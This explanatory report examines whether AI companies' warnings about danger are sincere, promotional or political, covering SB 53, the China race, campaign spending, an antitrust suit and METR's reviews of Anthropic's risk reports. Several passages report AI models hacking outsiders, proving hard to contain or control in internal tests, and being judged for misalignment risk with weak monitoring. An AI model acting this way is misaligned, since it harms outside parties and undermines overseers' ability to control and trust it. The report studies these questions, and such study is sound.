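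Several of the bill's critics also attacked its exemption for smaller companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", because a small company could build a dangerous model too. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. This was a reasonable objection, since Newsom's expert group had made the same point. But if legislators had accepted it, SB 53 would have been harder on startups. Sacks had accused Anthropic of damaging startups, but on this question Anthropic was protecting them from a change that business lobbyists wanted.

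People can exaggerate the threat from regulation as well as the threat from AI. In August 2025, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter warning that regulation would push startups out of California. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage", according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. His language was harsh, but the pending bill had largely avoided the danger the letter described.

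A narrower version of the capture charge still stands. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It warned that without the law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Such a law costs Anthropic very little and stops its large rivals from saving money by doing less. Anthropic therefore stood to gain, though more at the expense of OpenAI, Google and Meta than of startups. But a company that sincerely feared a race to cut corners would want the same law. One way to tell the difference, based on Yandle's scrubber example, is to check whether the rule has a feature that helps its corporate backers without serving its stated purpose. SB 53 has no obvious feature of that kind.

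A licensing system would deserve more suspicion. If an agency had to approve each model, a startup could run out of money while it waited, and a large company would have the lawyers and contacts to move faster. Sacks made this complaint when the quarrel resumed in August 2026, predicting "long queues" at any such agency (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He was responding to a post by Amodei, who wrote that Anthropic tried to make proposals that slowed down the leading companies and helped smaller competitors, and that whether regulation led to capture depended on its content. SB 53 supports Amodei on both points, but it is little evidence of how an agency with the power to refuse permission would turn out.

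Sacks summed up the disagreement by writing that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute" while his own side thought it was "too powerful to centralize". Both sides assume that AI is enormously powerful. Sacks was alarmed about who might control it, though he described alarm about what it might do as fear-mongering.

### The race with China

Sacks also objected that an AI agency would handicap the United States against China. This is probably the most influential threat narrative used against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind it, that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race.

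The companies made the argument in writing in March 2025, in response to a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. Without that right, it said, the race was effectively over. Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Anthropic also cited China, but argued for more government oversight, including tighter controls on chip exports and government testing of AI models for security risks.

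Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Legislators had heard such arguments mostly from the industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six Senate hearings that began with Altman's appearance in 2023. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented technology companies, and Leach argues that the way they described AI made some kinds of regulation look unworkable or even anti-American.

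According to Abiri, the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if the lead a country gains by skipping rules lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and moving faster makes the country safer. He thinks all three assumptions are false. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead does not last. Clear rules can speed companies up by reducing uncertainty. A race without rules makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely for every country, including the winner.

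The shrinking gap counts against the idea that deregulation can secure lasting dominance. But it can also support the case for deregulation, because a country that is only three months ahead would lose its whole lead to a three-month delay. Rapid copying also weakens safety rules. If Chinese developers can reproduce an American model within months, American rules alone will not contain its dangerous abilities for long. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation concerns environmental rules. That research shows that regulation often costs less than industries predict, but the cost of pollution limits is a poor guide to the cost of testing an AI model.

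His third argument itself exaggerates some threats. He writes that in the medium term deregulation will put the ability to make biological weapons "in everyone's hands", and that in the long term it "guarantees" the deployment of systems nobody can control. Either might happen, but no evidence could justify such certainty.

Sacks was also only partly right that China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn points out that Chinese rules on labeling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones, and since 2023 China has made companies go through a government review before offering chatbots to the public. Chinese companies already face something like the queue that Sacks feared. But the review largely covers politically sensitive content, so he may well be right that China would not test its models for catastrophic risks the way American safety advocates want.

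### Accusations that Chinese companies copied American models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic said the three companies had done it to a competitor's model, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

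Anthropic reported more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. It also described some of the prompts, such as requests that Claude write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and information from industry partners. It did not publish the logs or the accounts, so outsiders could not check the attribution.

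None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' questions about the charge. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek had responded to a similar accusation from OpenAI. It said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that web pages in its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since such text was common online by then, but it does not address an accusation about fraudulent accounts. Other critics thought it hypocritical of Anthropic to complain of copying, because it had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is a fair point about Anthropic's standing to complain, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies did what they were accused of.

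Anthropic used the accusation to argue for controls on chip exports. Many people had taken the rapid progress of Chinese models as a sign that the controls were failing. Anthropic replied that some of this progress came from copying American models, and that large-scale copying also requires advanced chips. It also warned that copied models might lack safeguards against uses such as biological weapons.

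The evidence Anthropic published, if accurate, shows that the companies collected Claude's answers, but not how much those answers improved their models, which is what the argument about export controls depends on. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to that improvement, because a small number of well-chosen examples can improve a model more than millions of ordinary ones. DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three companies, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Anthropic would gain from tighter controls, because Chinese companies sell cheaper alternatives to its products. But it had already stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei said meant giving up significant revenue.

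### Legislators and campaign money

Politicians also use AI threats for their own purposes. In February 2025 August Pfluger, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which would require the Department of Homeland Security to report every year on how terrorist groups use generative AI. The House passed it that November. Voting for such a bill lets members show concern about two frightening subjects at once with very little political risk, since it bans no product and restricts no company.

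The bill might still do some good. There is little public evidence of what terrorists have gained from chatbots, and the bill asks for an account of incidents in the preceding year, which could show that the threat is smaller than people fear. But an agency that must describe a threat every year may rarely call it negligible. The reports' value would depend largely on whether they distinguished a terrorist's use of a chatbot from any advantage it gave him.

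Far more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started work in August 2025 for the 2026 midterms. It wanted one light national standard instead of differing state laws, which it warned would help China. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill much like SB 53, except that the version the legislature passed included fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Meta set up its own political groups to support industry-friendly candidates.

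On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Critics could say that Anthropic was paying for regulation as well as arguing for it. But if election spending proves a hidden motive, it also proves one for Leading the Future, which had several times as much to spend. Anyone who claims that an AI company expects to profit from strict rules would also have to explain why so many of its competitors and their investors were paying to prevent them.

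The advertisements didn't necessarily mention the dangers that motivated the donors. One attacked Bores over work that his former employer, the software company Palantir, did for immigration enforcement. The donors presumably thought voters in his Manhattan district cared more about immigration than about AI regulation.

### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit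 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The complaint traces the coordination to July 2026, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

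This is a more economically plausible story of corporate self-interest than the one about SB 53. A leading company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, but if all of them slow down together, each keeps its place and can charge the same prices while spending less on improvements. The plan would work badly as a cartel unless everyone joined, though, because companies outside it could catch up. It was also announced in an essay that asks the government to monitor it, which is unusual for a cartel.

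The legal question is likely to be whether four executives who publicly praised the same idea had agreed to anything. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, but not from holding similar opinions. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety discussions, which could mean that he was trying to stay within the law or that he knew the plan might break it. Altman gave the plaintiffs more useful evidence when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before it began.

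People had worried about this conflict before the suit. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust law may discourage companies from testing safety together and sharing information, even where everyone would benefit. In May 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that usually campaigns against regulation, asked federal agencies for "clear antitrust safe harbors" for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. It preferred industry-led action and reached a position close to Amodei's from a very different starting point.

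The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned of the danger, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. Amodei had used the fear of losing control of AI to argue for a joint slowdown, and Rowley was using it to stop one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and said that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

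## The case that the warnings are sincere

Defenders of the AI companies point out that many people who warn about AI began doing so long before they had anything to sell, and that some gave up money or jobs to do it. Many critics, including Seymour, accept that these people are sincere but reply that a company can profit from a sincere warning as easily as from a false one.

### Belief before profit

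In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. These warnings all predate ChatGPT, so the fear did not begin as marketing for it.

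Critics can answer that fear of AI helped create the companies. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky has argued for about two decades that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Several founders decided that because the technology was dangerous, they should build it before someone less careful did, and they raised money on that basis. Turing's worry about machines in general also isn't evidence of what any particular model can do.

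The best-known evidence that defenders of the warnings cite is the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. The one-sentence statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, but so did more than 100 professors of AI, most of whom were not selling chatbots. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists.

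The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that some of the people raising the alarm had invested billions in the companies. That is true of the investors but hardly of the professors, although professors do gain grants and attention when their subject seems urgent. A larger weakness is that the one-sentence statement gives no probability or date, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent over a century could sign it alongside someone who expected to die of it. A statement also includes only people who agree with it. Grace and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by surveying 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Most of the researchers they contacted did not reply, but the result makes it hard to claim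 that only executives talk about the worry.

Some people also left a job or risked money so that they could speak freely. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how it affected the company. Critics can reply that he was 75 and already rich, and that the warnings made him more famous. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down after the press reported its exit agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. He did not know that he would keep them when he refused, so his decision is very strong evidence that he was sincere.

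A resignation shows what someone believes, but the belief may be about more than AI. A safety researcher who left Anthropic in early 2026 wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to ArcaMax. The people who resign from Anthropic are also an unusual group. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, had joined because of the company's reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, a news site. If a company attracts people who already fear AI, their fear does not independently confirm what the company tells the public.

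Defenders also argue that hardly any other industry advertises by saying its product may kill the customer. Airlines do not run commercials about crashes, and arms makers advertise the danger their products pose to other people, not to the buyer. Still, a company can benefit from a warning that nobody finds attractive. American cigarette makers have printed health warnings since 1966 because Congress required it, and they later used the labels in court to argue that smokers had known the risk.

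Warnings can also be profitable without anyone bending the truth. Suppose some founders fear AI and others do not, all of them say what they think, and investors and recruits prefer the fearful ones. After a few years, the fearful founders would run the largest companies. The industry's warnings would then be honest but more alarming than the average opinion of the people who set out to build AI.

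### Why a biased speaker's warning carries little information

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it, so the listener has to discount it for the sender's interest. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener who knows the sender's bias can learn from such a message.

Suppose the true danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A company knows the number, and a government that doesn't know it wants to take precautions that match it. The company wants the precautions to be 0.1 higher than the danger calls for, perhaps because alarm brings it attention. Each side is worse off the further the precautions are from what it wants.

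The company cannot credibly report the exact level of danger. If the government believed exact figures, a company facing a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and the figures would soon be uninformative. Vaguer messages can remain credible. For example, the company could say only "low" or "high", with the boundary between them at some level *a*.

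- After "low", the danger lies somewhere between 0 and *a*, so the government's best response is the middle of that range, *a*/2.
- After "high", the danger lies between *a* and 1, so the best response is (*a* + 1)/2.
- A company whose danger is exactly *a* wants a response of *a* + 0.1. It must be indifferent between the two messages, or companies just to one side of the boundary would lie. That happens when the response it wants is halfway between the two it can get: *a* + 0.1 = (2*a* + 1)/4.
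- Solving this gives *a* = 0.3.

The government responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. No third message is possible, because the same condition makes each range 0.4 longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest range had no length, three ranges would add up to 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than 1.

"High" therefore covers 70 percent of all cases. It raises the government's estimate from 0.5 to 0.65, but the danger could still be anything from 0.3 to 1. "Low" is rarer and narrows the range much more, because a company that likes alarm has little reason to say it falsely. If the bias were 0.25 or more, the government would learn nothing, even with only two possible messages.

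The bias of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the model is simplified. In it, the company knows exactly how dangerous the technology is, while real companies are guessing. The government knows which way the company leans and by how much. The company speaks once and has no reputation to protect, no rival or former employee contradicts it, and the government can't inspect anything. The model also doesn't treat staff who have sincerely talked themselves into a higher estimate as a separate case. The government should discount their word just as it would if they were exaggerating on purpose.

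### What the warnings have cost

A listener can learn more from a costly signal, an act so expensive that someone who didn't believe the message would be unlikely to do it. Suppose that delaying a model costs a company $300 million in sales and brings it publicity worth $100 million. A company that sees no danger loses $200 million by waiting. Another company thinks an immediate release carries a 5 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster, which the delay would prevent. It avoids an expected loss of $500 million, so it gains by waiting. Since only the second company gains, a delay is evidence that a company sees a danger. But if the publicity were worth $400 million, both companies would gain by waiting, and the delay would not show which of them saw a danger.

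By this measure, speeches, essays and open letters require almost no sacrifice. Risk disclosures in stock market filings require only a little more, though they look more serious. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

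The State of AI argues that existential risk had been an "unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until the company had to discuss it in a document that carries legal liability. That liability is real, but it mostly encourages companies to list more risks. Investors can sue over an important risk that a company left out, but they would have a hard time suing over one that it disclosed and that never came true. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the law requires such disclosures of every company that goes public. The founders also used promotional framing in the filing, telling investors that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complained that the company had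 written little about the risks to people other than investors.

Supporting binding rules can require a greater sacrifice, depending on the rule. SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to do what it already did, though supporting it brought the company trouble with the White House. In October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill at all. A company that proposes a weaker rule to replace stronger ones is saving money, even if it also warns of danger.

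Of these actions, holding back a finished product requires the largest sacrifice. Amodei said that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and did not make them generally available until June, giving up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*). Revenue from partners and heavy publicity may have offset some of this, so the net loss is uncertain. But time matters in this business, and by October, according to Anthropic, a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have also both reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Outsiders can't easily tell how much time either company lost.

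Amodei listed the Mythos delay among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. He was responding to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine counterexamples, including $500 billion in deals for computing power. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's nine came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Some also have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. One was a 5 percent stock contribution to a public benefit fund, which a company could make without fearing its product. Strict filters on biology questions are better evidence, since Amodei says that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

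The item on Calvin's list that most damages the defenders' case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was discarding a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

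A promise to stop later is easy to make while the day is far off, and it becomes strong evidence of belief only when someone keeps it. Anthropic's promise was therefore weak evidence that it believed its own warnings, and dropping the promise does not prove disbelief. A company that feared AI might still think that pausing alone would only let others take the lead, and a company without that fear would also want to be rid of the promise. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, but in November an outside group found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

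On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short statement criticizing the company. Amodei had signed the center's earlier statement in 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and by November 24 the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's announcement also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

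Signing this statement also required little sacrifice, and some signers had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and now runs another AI company. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so concern that Anthropic was moving too quickly was presumably not his reason for signing. The statement weakens Anthropic's claim to be careful, but it does not support the idea that the danger is made up, because its organizers think the danger is real and that Anthropic is adding to it.

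### Whether fear helps the industry

Polls from 2026 suggest that frightening people does not help AI companies. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent held that view and only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each.

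This hostility does the companies some harm. *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Lists Public Resistance to AI as Key Risk* reports that the company warned investors about a public backlash and about local opposition to data centers, which 75 percent of Americans now oppose. A company that needs new buildings and electricity has little to gain from frightening the people who live nearby. But the backlash did not keep investors away. Within days of the listing, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that was losing its old allies in the safety movement.

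The polls do not show how much of the fear came from the companies' warnings. People also worry about their jobs and their electricity bills. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous, although the companies' warnings are available everywhere.

Fear might also hurt the industry but help one company in it. Nervous customers may prefer whichever seller seems most careful, and that seller alone benefits from its reputation, while the backlash also hurts its competitors. This is the most plausible commercial motive for Anthropic in particular. It would not explain warnings from companies without such a reputation, and it works only as long as people believe the company is careful.

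### Reasons to play the danger down

AI companies, like oil companies, have a reason to play down the harm their products do, because admitting it can lead to lawsuits and regulation. A company that calls its own model dangerous may have to delay the release, explain itself to legislators and be held responsible for any accident that follows.

Crawford and Sobel's result reverses when the speaker has a bias of 0.1 toward understatement. The boundary moves to 0.7, so "low" covers 70 percent of cases and becomes the less informative message. An AI company may have both biases, depending on the subject. It gains most if the public believes that AI in general is dangerous and that its own current product is safe. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of goals their makers did not intend, as low. In September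 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. The two statements are consistent, since one concerns existing models and the other future ones, but a self-interested company would also want to make both.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the claim of low risk in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that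 Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A rating that rests on limited capability has to be redone whenever the models improve. METR found a similar pattern when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support a rating of "very low" risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

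Anthropic also played down some incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. According to Calvin, it told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as a sign that the model had bad goals. It later backed away from this claim, and Amodei has admitted that it could have handled the matter better. Yet the company has published things that a company trying only to reassure people would have left out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, includes headings on training a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

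Some employees are more alarmed than their employers' public statements suggest. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios (2026) reported on November 24 that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

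Critics could call the report the best advertisement yet, since it made public that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones on sale. It appeared less than a week after Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and employees often own shares. But some of the insiders wanted training to stop, which would hurt the value of those shares. Outsiders have not seen the tests, so the report is better evidence that many employees are worried than that the models are as dangerous as they think.

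### Where the three views part

People who see the warnings as marketing, as political tools or as sincere could agree about nearly every motive described so far, but they would expect different answers to three factual questions.

One question is whether warnings benefit the companies that issue them. The marketing view holds only if warnings bring in customers or investors, and the political view only if they lead to favorable laws. If the warnings are sincere, companies should keep issuing them even when doing so hurts the business. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can compare its share price with those of similar companies on days when it issues a warning. They may find that warnings help one company and hurt the rest.

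Another question is whether the incidents that companies report show real capability, since an engineer who is honestly frightened can still misread a test. If the reports are mainly promotional, outsiders who examine them should find that the model had more human help or an easier target than the announcement suggested. If they are accurate, other people should find the same thing the company did. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks most company claims about losing control of AI are too "high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove.

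The remaining question is whether outsiders can check. In September Amodei promised METR continuing access like that of employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time and because METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside. METR has nonetheless published unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing from it, though METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

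The arrangement worked less well in November, when METR had far more access. METR could state its overall conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason if the danger is real, but a company exaggerating the danger could use the same reason as an excuse. Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions instead of relying on the evaluator's judgment or the company's.

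## How a claim grows between the finding and the headline

Few people read a METR review or a security company's technical report. Most read a news story about it, or a story based on another story, and by then the claim is often stronger than anything the original authors wrote. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, because each writer may change only a few words. The same changes keep recurring:

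- A demonstration becomes an event. Researchers build a harmful program in a laboratory, and a reporter writes that someone has found it in use.
- Caveats and denominators disappear. "Most of the victims who answered our survey" becomes "most attacks".
- A respected institution lends its name. A vendor publishes a figure together with a university, and the headline credits the university.
- Later articles cite earlier ones, so one source looks like ten.
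- Officials cite the articles, and reporters then cite the officials.

Many of the examples concern ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) is about attacks, but the story's first sentence is about 84 percent of surveyed victims. If 100 victims each suffered five attacks, and 84 of them thought criminals had used AI in one of the five, then 84 percent of victims would link AI to an attack, but they would link it to only 84 of 500 attacks, or about 17 percent.

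Victims also have trouble knowing what tools an attacker used, since an email written by a chatbot looks much like one written by a fluent person. The survey described in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) therefore measures what victims believe happened, which may not be what did happen.

Institutions can lend their names to claims they did not research. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, republished *87% of Security Professionals See More AI Threats* (2026), a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI-based defenses. A hurried reader of the Alliance's website could easily mistake the survey for the Alliance's own.

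Vendors' claims can also reach officials in few steps. Cynthia Kaiser spent two decades at the FBI and now works for Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware. *The 'year of AI'* (Allison, 2026) reported Kaiser's warnings about AI, and she also testified to a House committee for Halcyon (2026). She told the committee whom she represented, and nothing suggests that she exaggerated. But if a member of Congress repeats a vendor's testimony, it sounds like a government finding.

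### Availability cascades

In a 1999 article on how governments regulate risk, Kuran and Sunstein described availability cascades, in which repetition makes a belief seem more plausible. They traced the effect to the psychological finding that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example.

People go along with a threat claim for two reasons. Some have no knowledge of their own and reasonably take other people's apparent belief as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. A company's head of security who calls AI attacks overblown will look foolish if the next attack uses AI, while one who repeats the warning risks very little.

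One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the CBS program *60 Minutes* told viewers that Alar could give children cancer. Apple sales fell, and the manufacturer withdrew the chemical within months. Kuran and Sunstein thought the alarm was far out of proportion to the danger. But the Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that long exposure carried some cancer risk, and people still argue over whether the scare was a mistake.

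Repetition misleads people most when they mistake copies for independent confirmation. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true and then sees a report that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true. The probability rises to 50 percent. Two more reports of the same quality would raise it to about 94 percent if their authors had checked the claim separately, but it should stay at 50 percent if they had only copied the first report.

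The people who pass claims along have reasons not to check them closely. Vendors sell protection against the threat. Journalists attract readers with frightening numbers, and checking the calculation behind one can take longer than writing the story. Academics want attention for their work, and their research centers need sponsors. Officials get blamed far more often for ignoring threats than for overstating them.

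### The claim that AI drives 80 percent of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated April 10, 2025, attributed 80.83 percent of recorded ransomware events in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI". Before any journalist saw the paper, the summary at the front had already turned this finding about gangs into a claim about their attacks: "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks." The subtitle made the same claim: *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*.

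The figure comes from dividing 2,272 attacks by 2,811. The paper does not explain where these totals come from, but its tables add up to them exactly:

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as using AI | Source cited for the gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
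| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Blog post by Darktrace |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Halcyon page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Check Point report on the gang's use of AI |

Ten gangs carried out the 2,811 attacks, and the eight that the authors counted as using AI carried out 2,272 of them. So 80.83 percent is the eight gangs' share of the ten gangs' attacks. Many other gangs were active that year. The security company NCC Group counted 5,263 ransomware attacks in 2024. Even if the eight gangs had used AI every time, their AI attacks would have made up about 43 percent of that total.

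The paper describes no test of whether AI played a part in any particular attack. If it classified a gang as using AI, it counted all of that gang's attacks as involving AI. If one member of LockBit had asked a chatbot to polish a ransom note, all 815 of LockBit's attacks would have counted.

The evidence for classifying the gangs was also thin. The authors do not explain what in the four government advisories shows any use of AI. The page cited for Akira is a prediction about the following year. Only the source for FunkSec is plainly about a gang's own use of AI, and FunkSec accounted for less than 3 percent of the attacks. There are other signs of carelessness, such as listing Play and Medusa among the top ten "AI associated" gangs but leaving them out of the 80.83 percent. The authors credit RansomHub with 117 attacks in 2023, although the advisory they cite dates the gang's start to February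 2024.

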